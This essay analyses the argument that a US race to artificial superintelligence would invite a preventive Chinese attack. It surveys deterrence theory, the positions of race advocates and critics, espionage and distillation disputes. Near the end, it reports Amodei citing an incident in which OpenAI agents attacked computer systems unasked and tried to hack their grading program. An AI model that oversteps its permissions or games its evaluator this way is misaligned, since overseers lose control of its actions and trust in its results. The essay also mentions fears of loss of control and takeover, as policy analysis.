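# The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself by inviting attack

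## The proposals for a superintelligence race and the ideas needed to judge them

Since 2024, writers on American national security have disagreed about whether the United States should try to build artificial superintelligence before China does. Those in favour hold that the first state to build it could dominate every other, so the United States must not come second. Their critics reply that the attempt would endanger the United States, because a rival who also believed that the first to build it could dominate would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded.

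Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the critics' case in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Several of the proposals they oppose are modelled on it. Much of the dispute depends on what a few terms mean, and some of those terms have since come to mean other things in Washington.

### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

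Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match skilled humans on most or all such tasks. A state with AGI might grow stronger mainly by spreading it through its economy, and a rival that got AGI somewhat later could do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore built their argument on ASI, as the clearest case in which being first might be decisive.

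Politicians use the words more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar introduced in Congress in 2026, defines ASI as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition is close to AGI. President Trump went much further in September 2026 and ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order did not change the legal definition of AI but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the phrase already had a different technical meaning. A federal document that mentions super intelligence may now be referring to an ordinary chatbot.

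A decisive military advantage, which some authors call a "decisive strategic advantage", is superiority so great that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist or deter its holder. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI would confer this advantage only if it met two conditions. First, it would have to bring a very fast or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, rivals with their own projects could keep roughly level, and they would see the danger early enough to interfere. Second, it would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. A system that gave the United States better drones, logistics and codebreaking would be a great military asset, but it would not be decisive if China could still destroy American cities.

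### A race and a general lead

Here, a race means a state's effort to build ASI before its rivals, with speed ahead of other aims. The United States has an older, broader policy of staying ahead of China in technology generally. Katzke and Futerman judged in late 2024 that this was still the dominant view in American politics, and that calls for a race to ASI had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. They do not oppose a general lead in technology, and they argue that a state can keep one without racing to ASI.

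The language of two orders by Trump has since made this distinction less clear, though neither order creates a project to build ASI. The first, from January 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The second, published in the Federal Register in December 2025, describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", though its target was regulation by individual American states.

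Trump's own remarks come closer to proposing a race. He told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two weeks later he refused to slow down or to cooperate with China, saying the United States was "leading by a lot". His remarks meet half of the definition by putting speed first, but they are about AI as a whole rather than superintelligence.

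Katzke and Futerman have not always kept this distinction clear themselves. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version of their argument published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in April 2025, they wrote that the United States "seems to be moving in that direction". They cited new export controls on AI chips and models, an order by President Biden to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and Stargate, a private data-centre venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. (The Manhattan Project, by their figure, cost around $30 billion after adjustment for inflation.) These are weak evidence of a race, because they would help a state that wanted a stronger economy and a comfortable lead in ordinary AI as much as one that wanted to reach ASI first.

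### How the question arose

Before 2024, much of the worry about an AI race concerned companies and research teams. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of competing development teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In 2024 the discussion turned to competition between countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American-led effort in June. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, published essays in July and October arguing that democracies should lead in AI. In November a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Because the commission's proposal was for AGI and not ASI, an argument about ASI applies to it only if AGI would itself be decisive or would quickly lead to something that was.

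Others opposed a race. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called for AI arms control in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in 2024 about the dangers of AGI for international security. Some authors wanted a single international project, and others wanted a worldwide moratorium. Many of these proposals appealed to the safety of humanity in general, while Katzke and Futerman addressed readers who care about the security of the United States and think that racing serves it.

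Their paper is dated December 2024 and comes from Convergence Analysis, which describes itself in *Announcing Convergence Analysis* as a research non-profit and think tank. A public summary, *The Manhattan Trap*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 21 January 2025, the same day that Trump announced his support for Stargate. The summary is credited to Katzke and Deogin (2025), and "Deogin" is evidently Futerman's username. Katzke worked earlier at the Center for AI Safety and has since gone to Harvard Law School, according to the profile *Corin Katzke* at LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI. Futerman is an independent researcher and a student at Oxford who works on catastrophic risks from AI and from solar radiation modification, meaning schemes to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, according to the author page *Gideon Futerman* at AI Frontiers. The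 two draw their strategic theory from an older generation of scholars, among them Thomas Schelling on deterrence and Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis on the behaviour of states.

### Why surviving forces deter

Nuclear weapons protect a country by threatening an attacker with more damage than the attack is worth. They do little to block the attack itself. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its enemy could destroy 90 percent of them in a surprise strike, leaving thirty. If half of those fail or are shot down by missile defences, fifteen still arrive, and hardly any war aim is worth losing fifteen cities. So the enemy holds back, even if it would win the war that followed. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a single major city.

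On this account, deterrence depends on the weapons that an attacker expects would survive a first strike. Nuclear powers spend heavily on these weapons, hiding submarines in the ocean, moving launchers by road and rail, and burying missiles in hardened silos. When each side has such forces, neither gains by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Strategists call this strategic stability. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the idea into a joint statement in June 1990, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the only formal agreement on the subject to date. The two governments wanted to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by prioritizing weapons that would survive one. Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which also depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other.

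If a new technology let the attacker destroy 99.9 percent of the 300 warheads in the example, the expected number of surviving warheads would fall from thirty to less than one, and the attacker could hope to escape retaliation altogether. Better sensors might do this by finding submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker might also leave the weapons intact and cut the communications that carry the order to fire. The AI Frontiers article gives the example of superhuman cyberattack.

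A state that expects its rival to acquire such a technology has the most power to object while the rival is still building it. Once the technology works, the state can no longer threaten retaliation and has little left to bargain with. Its fear therefore comes before the weapon does, and depends on what it believes the weapon will do, which may be quite different from what the weapon turns out to do. Katzke and Futerman argue that the state loses its deterrent by definition, because if deterrence still worked after one state had ASI, then ASI would not have given that state a decisive advantage.

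### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state that fears being disarmed might strike first, either preemptively or preventively, and the two terms are easily confused. A preemptive attack forestalls an enemy attack that seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A state attacks preventively when the balance of power is shifting and it would rather act now than face a stronger enemy later. An example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, at a time when Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

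Katzke and Futerman call the strikes they have in mind "preemptive", meaning only that they would come before ASI exists. In standard usage, most of them would be "preventive". An exception might be a strike in the last days of a project by a rival convinced that the finished system would disarm it within hours.

The choice of word affects how likely an attack looks. A government that expects missiles tomorrow cannot wait, but one that expects to lose its deterrent in three years can gather intelligence, issue threats, try sabotage, negotiate, or hope the project fails, and any of these may leave it with no need to strike. The two cases also differ in law. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence usually cite the test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, which requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming". The threat from a data centre that might produce ASI some years from now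 would hardly meet that test.

### What states want, and what the critics may assume

To predict how a rival would respond, Katzke and Futerman adopt defensive realism, the theory that states act mainly to protect their survival and security rather than to expand. (Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think that great powers seek as much power as they can get.) Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are to some extent rational and understand what ASI could do. Advocates of racing need these assumptions as much as their critics do. They say they fear what an adversary would do with ASI, and a government that had never thought about ASI would have no reason to hurry.

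A state that follows defensive realism can still choose to build a dangerous technology. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that is about to build ASI and believes there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of the system and humanity will not survive. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI and either lose control in the same way or gain military dominance. A defensive realist government counts loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, since either one ends its independence, so it builds ASI because the 10 percent risk is lower.

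Many people would find that decision monstrous. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman quote the remark but do not base their argument on it, because they want to persuade a government that would take the 10 percent gamble.

Katzke and Futerman show this restraint because their argument is an internal critique, in which the critic grants an opponent's assumptions and shows that they undermine the opponent's conclusion. To see how this could work in the same example, suppose that building ASI also brings a chance of war with China, and that the war would be as disastrous as losing control. Once that chance passes about 11 percent, the combined risk of building ASI passes 20 percent, and the same calculation favours not building it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of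 war. They claim that anyone who thinks ASI would be decisive must also think that China has a strong reason to stop an American project.

Katzke and Futerman can therefore leave open whether ASI would be decisive. If it would not be, the advocates lose their main reason to race. But an advocate could fall back on the more modest claim that ASI would bring an advantage large enough to justify some haste but too small to make China risk a war. The critique is also only partly internal, because Katzke and Futerman add two claims to what their opponents already believe. They think that China would see the project coming, and that Chinese leaders might judge that a limited strike could remove the American lead without setting off a full nuclear war. A person can believe that ASI would be decisive, and that states are rational and fearful, and still doubt both claims.

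## The case for racing, as its advocates make it

Advocates of a race to ASI have written essays, opinion articles and official recommendations, but they rarely set out their argument step by step. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. ASI is feasible soon, within years rather than decades.
2. The first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage.
3. For the United States and its allies, an authoritarian state with that advantage would be intolerable.
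4. China is racing to build ASI, or will race once its leaders see what ASI can do.
5. The United States can get there first, and the dangers of trying are smaller than the dangers of letting China win.

Advocates conclude that the United States should therefore race. They often skip the comparison of dangers, the part Katzke and Futerman attack. How much their critique weakens an advocate's case depends on how much of the list the advocate accepts.

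### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts nearly all of the argument. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he measured AI progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about another half, for a combined tenfold gain each year. In four years, this kind of growth had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student. He thought another jump of that size could plausibly produce AGI by 2027.

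ASI would follow when AI systems took over AI research. A company could run millions of copies of an automated researcher, and Aschenbrenner thought they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is a 100,000-fold gain, starting from a system already as able as a person. Events have since moved closer to what he predicted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

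Aschenbrenner supported the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and it defeated a large army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting with few losses of its own. If ASI could compress decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years might create a gap as wide as the one in 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argued that such weapons would not protect a state that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its nuclear forces, and better missile defences could stop any missiles that were left. Other authors doubt much of this.

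He also thought China could catch up, although its companies trailed in 2024. They could steal algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from American laboratories, whose security he considered dismal, and China could build power stations and data centres faster. He therefore wanted the laboratories to tighten their security immediately, and he expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He feared that if China won, nobody could ever overthrow a dictator who commanded loyal robotic soldiers and police.

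Aschenbrenner argued for speed partly on safety grounds. He expected the move from AGI to ASI to be the most dangerous period. If only a month or two separated the United States from China, both would rush through it, and neither would risk stopping to check whether it still controlled its systems. Going faster early on could give the United States what he called a healthy lead, of perhaps a year or two, which would let it spend some months on safety and still finish first. Critics doubt that a government in a race would ever think its lead long enough to give up part of it for safety.

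### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman made a milder case in 2024. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is mostly about what AI could do in areas such as medicine and poverty, but it also proposes an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chains, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries to gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one. It would use that lead to build military superiority while sharing the benefits of AI with a widening circle of supporters. Amodei hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually take the same bargain rather than keep competing with a stronger foe.

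A temporary lead might be enough because AI can help build better AI. Amodei wrote in an early 2025 essay that such a lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Murrell, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). Murrell also noted that Amodei was careful to say only that the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. Amodei was less careful about dates in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article he wrote with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, which predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

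Altman's July 2024 article in the *Washington Post* presented a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to keep and extend their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international norms for AI, and said these would require talking to China. Neither he nor Amodei asked for a Manhattan Project.

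Anthropic, Amodei's company, has since put more weight on keeping a lead than on winning one. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and already hold a substantial lead in computing power, so their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". This is a defence of export controls, and a state could follow the advice without putting speed ahead of everything else.

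### What Washington adopted

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a new Manhattan Project in November 2024, went further than either company head. Under its plan, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI projects the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is close to what other authors call ASI, so Katzke and Futerman's critique fits the proposal better than the term "AGI" suggests.

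The Trump administration used the language of a race without adopting a crash programme for ASI. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with measures to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and power, sell American AI to allies and enforce chip export controls. The White House reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Such benefits fall well short of a decisive advantage, so the plan gives China less reason to attack than a crash programme would, and gives the United States less reason to accept great risks for speed.

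The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American policy came to focus on China. In its account, the worry in 2021 and 2022 was misuse of advanced AI in general, which then narrowed to the fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". Much of the official language is indeed vague about these advantages, but Aschenbrenner named the submarines, launchers and warheads he thought ASI would put at risk.

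### How advocates can answer the fear of war

Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Altman and the commission all wrote before *The Manhattan Trap* appeared, so none of them was answering it. But Aschenbrenner had already seen the danger of an attack. He wrote that once it became clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share in the peaceful benefits of ASI and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for China accepting rules against the spread of ASI. He proposed this partly to head off a last military attempt by China to sabotage the American effort.

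The timing makes this offer hard to accept, because nothing would hold the United States to its promise once ASI worked. Aschenbrenner had little hope for an earlier agreement between equals, because either side could break out of it and reach ASI within months.

Advocates have a better reply, although Aschenbrenner does not put it this way. If China is going to race whatever the United States does, war remains a danger even if the United States holds back, because it would then have to decide whether to bomb China's data centres as China approached ASI. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement under which both countries stop, so an advocate who relies on it must also show that no such agreement is possible.

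One could also argue, though this too is a reconstruction, that nuclear deterrence protects the project until ASI works. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States could still destroy Chinese cities. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might expect that a limited strike would not escalate.

### Kreps's argument that speed brings stability

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether speed is itself a danger. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open route to AGI could make war less likely. Her chapter does not mention Katzke and Futerman, but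 it bears directly on their main argument.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from Robert Jervis. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that the weapons are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm as well. Each may fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the problem worse because there are no missiles to count. Progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and much of it belongs to companies whose plans may differ from their governments'.

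For Kreps, the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects a transformative technology and nobody knows how close the others are. "Uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation," she writes. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake, so she thinks it is better to get through it quickly and in view of others. It would be enough for rivals to see published evaluations, the scale of training runs and similar signs, and to adjust their expectations along the way. States would not have to publish their models.

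She also expects AGI to help keep the peace once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, testing how sanctions would rebound on the country that imposed them, what a blockade would do to politics at home, or whether a proxy war would spread. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other. She suggests that the sameness critics dislike in AI writing and art would be useful in a crisis. She considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic. Governments and companies would instead build their own platforms and agree on common ways to test them and report the results.

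Kreps considers several objections. A state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and China might decide that secrecy is to its advantage. She therefore proposes that states open up in small steps that others can verify. Systems that share flawed assumptions might lead every government into the same error, and occasional false outputs could build up over a long chain of decisions. Her remedies include tracking computing power, auditing hardware, monitoring energy use, and agreeing in advance on what to do when a system fails.

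Kreps's argument works best against slow, secret development, and is much less help to someone who believes that ASI will be decisive. If a Chinese government correctly sees that it will lose its nuclear deterrent next year, it is not miscalculating when it considers an attack, and a clearer view of American progress would only help it time the strike. Kreps avoids this problem by treating AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon, but that means giving up the premise that makes advocates want to race. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down to keep China from catching up, so a government could not easily follow both his advice and hers.

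Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and there would be much to gain from shortening such a long period of uncertainty. If ASI may arrive within a few years, that period is already short, and more speed would mainly leave governments less time to learn to understand one another.

### Where the advocates stand in late 2026

Amodei has changed his mind about speed. In his September essay he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do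 what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a healthy lead to gain time, except that Amodei thinks coordination could provide the time without giving up the lead. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

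In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still held that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Since he no longer puts speed first, he is not calling for a race in the strict sense. This shift was less sudden than it looked, because in January, according to Semafor, he had already told democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

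Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with the September essay, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

A month earlier, in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg had argued the other way in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, and that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any particular danger from AI. He allowed that American companies might take extra time over safety if they were more than a few months ahead. This is Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead, but with a lead of months instead of a year or two.

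Zuckerberg's reasons do not amount to a case for seeking a decisive advantage, though. He says competitors copy each other's innovations within months, and he wants to spread AI as widely as possible, partly by releasing models that anyone can use. A Chinese government that expected to catch up within months would have little reason to risk a war. He does think a single system could get far ahead, because an AI that improved itself on a fraction of the world's computing power might come to command more effective power than everyone else combined. He hopes to prevent this by having several laboratories reach that stage at about the same time and by keeping most computing power working on people's own goals. He writes much less in the essay about what happens if the laboratories belong to rival states.

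President Trump still says that whoever wins AI wins. He also told reporters in September that winning would itself help with the risks, according to Superville and Tang. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. David Sacks, who advises him on technology, told the company heads that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. Sacks ignored the reason they give for needing governments, which is that no company can bind its competitors, let alone those in China.

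Trump made some concessions. On 29 September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed and called it "a start". The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported within days of the accord that Trump would not go further with Beijing. China's government showed no enthusiasm for slowing down either. Its Foreign Ministry criticised the September appeals as fear-mongering, according to Scribner. That gives some support to the advocates' claim that China will not hold back, but it is hardly evidence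 that China is racing to ASI.

The change in Amodei's position matters less to Katzke and Futerman's argument than it might seem. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A slower pace does not answer that question, because China's reason to attack would be the same in 2031 as in 2028, though the later date would give its leaders more time both to prepare an attack and to negotiate.

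## Why a racing state may be attacked before it wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that China's reason to attack an American project follows from what advocates of racing already believe. A state that cannot keep pace in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's programme instead. Usually it doesn't need to, because a somewhat weaker country can still defend itself, but a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent cannot count on that. If Chinese leaders think that ASI would let the United States disarm them, and that the United States is about to build it, they have to treat the project as a threat to their survival.

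China would also have to treat a nuclear war with the United States as a threat to its survival, which ought to deter it from attacking. Katzke and Futerman grant that full-scale American retaliation would be about as bad for China as American ASI. Their argument therefore depends on China being able to launch a limited attack, short of all-out war, that destroys enough of the American project to remove its lead. The United States would want to avoid nuclear war too, so China could not be sure how it would respond. If China did nothing, it would face what the AI Frontiers article calls "permanent subordination", and a rational government might prefer the uncertain danger of attacking.

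Advocates have made this threat easy for China to see. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", meaning lasting dominance like that which the United States and its allies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

China would have to attack before ASI worked, without knowing when that would be. Since there would be no finished weapon to destroy, it would have to target what was needed to build one.

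### What an attacker would hit

Katzke and Futerman expect the targets to be data centres and chip factories, and the AI Frontiers article adds research facilities. Hitting a data centre immediately stops any training there. Hitting a chip factory doesn't affect chips already installed, but it cuts the supply of new ones until the factory is rebuilt. Many of the most important factories are outside the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

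The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman mention that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Their argument does not depend on China breaking that pledge, because a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike would not violate it. They think these milder options make an attack more likely, since Chinese leaders could expect a milder response.

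Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders believe an American project has a 30 percent chance of putting them at America's mercy if they leave it alone. They think a missile strike has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project and, independently, a 20 percent chance of escalating to all-out war, which they consider equally bad. Striking therefore carries a 20 percent risk of all-out war, plus a risk of about 5 percent that the conflict stays limited but the project survives and succeeds. The total is about 25 percent, which is lower than the 30 percent risk of leaving the project alone. If a cyberattack would work just as well with only a 5 percent chance of escalation, the total falls to about 11 percent, and the case for attacking is much stronger.

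The result depends just as much on whether the attack works. If the missile strike had only a 30 percent chance of stopping the project, the total risk would be about 37 percent, and China would do better to wait. A limited attack may well have such a low chance of success, because an attack restrained enough to keep the United States from escalating may also leave it able to rebuild. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

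### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a significant risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand what ASI meant, could not tell how close the United States was, or expected to win the race themselves.

If China had not noticed the importance of ASI, it would have no reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman answer that the United States would then have no reason to race, since advocates want to race only because they believe China is racing.

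This answer is too quick, because many advocates would be satisfied with the weaker claim that China will race once its leaders see what ASI can do. An advocate who expects that to happen in 2029 has a good reason to want the United States to finish in 2028, and would see China's ignorance as an opportunity. But it is hard to imagine China staying ignorant while the United States built ASI. A congressional commission has already publicly recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and a project on that scale would need so much money, electricity and computer hardware that it would be hard to hide.

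Rendall and colleagues still think that ignorance offers some protection, since superintelligence remains theoretical and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That ignorance is fading, at least in Chinese industry. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments. Wu does not speak for the Chinese government, but its officials very likely know about the announcement.

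A government can also understand the stakes of superintelligence and choose not to race. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If its leaders understand the stakes and have chosen not to race, they have good reason to fear an American project, and the United States has less reason to start one.

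Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could instead mislead China about its progress. China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They concede in a footnote that detection depends on how developers build AI today, using recognisable chips in the largest data centres. If developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms meant it needed much less computing power, a secret project would be harder to find.

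Readers who commented online when the paper appeared thought a determined state could hide a project even without such advances. It could centralise its computing power inside a steelworks that already draws large amounts of electricity, so anyone monitoring the power grid would see little change. One reader took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained strong models on limited hardware, as a sign that a few hundred very able people and a few thousand chips might be enough.

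Even if a state hid its project's electricity use, a rival's spies could still look for large purchases of chips, or for leading researchers who had stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Concealment also seems easier for China, where the state controls much of industry and the press, than for the United States, where companies compete to announce their latest models. So the objection is better evidence that the United States might miss a Chinese project than that it could safely hide its own.

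Another reader suggested that the government could race with plausible deniability by leaving the work to private companies, speeding up their building permits, giving them military contracts and denying that any national project existed. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. But companies have so far sold increasingly capable models while developing the next ones, so the approach to ASI might look to China like ordinary growth in cloud computing. This would make China less certain but not necessarily calmer, since it might come to suspect every large data centre.

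If China thought it had a good enough chance of building ASI first, it would not need to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but point out that the United States would then be in a dangerously close race, with almost all AI development resources going into ASI and no time to spare for safety. It would lose the healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wanted it to have, partly for the sake of safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners on safety is also greatest when two rivals are nearly level.

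If each country would refrain from attacking only if it thought it had a better than even chance of winning the race, peace would require at least one of them to overestimate its chances. Perhaps one would. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues treat such disagreement as a cause of war, because each side may expect to win the fighting. In a race to ASI, it might also delay war until the losing side found out it was behind.

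Mutual optimism would not keep Russia from attacking. Katzke and Futerman name only the United States and China as likely competitors to build ASI, but they list Russia among the nuclear powers that an American project would threaten. If Russia had no hope of winning, it would hold back only if it were deceived about the project or unaware of it.

Their list also leaves out reasons a rival might hold back even if it understood ASI, saw the project and expected to lose. It might think an attack would fail or could not be kept limited, or it might believe an American promise not to use ASI for domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot or will not make such a promise credible.

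### The espionage dilemma

China would lose less by stealing the American work than by bombing it. Katzke and Futerman worry most about the theft of model weights, because a rival that copied them could quickly close much of the gap without paying for the research and training behind them. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, the highest of which means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They doubt that any quick fix would take a company to level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

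The United States could make theft harder by cutting the project's computers off from outside networks and keeping its staff under intense surveillance. Katzke and Futerman expect these measures to be expensive and to deter talented researchers. The measures would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it more vulnerable to a single military attack. Even then, spies could bribe or blackmail someone, an employee could make a mistake, or a scientist could decide that ASI was too dangerous for one country to own.

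If Chinese espionage succeeds, China can keep pace using research the United States paid for. If it fails, China loses a peaceful way to keep up and has more reason to attack.

The dilemma is less clear-cut when only some secrets leak. Suppose China steals every American model, but always six months late. If AI is improving slowly, that may be close enough to keep China's leaders calm. If AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, six months may be decisive, and China will mostly learn from the stolen models how far behind it is. The United States would then keep its lead while alarming China, which may be more dangerous than either perfect secrecy or none.

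### Chinese distillation of American models

In 2026 the two governments argued publicly about distillation, a milder way for a rival to keep up. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and uses them to train a weaker "student". The developer only needs to be able to ask the teacher questions, and never sees its weights.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American systems since at least late 2024. They said Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to the agencies, the companies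 got around regional restrictions through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and said it had greatly shortened their development times and cut their costs.

The advisory gets at least one date wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it does not refute the main accusation.

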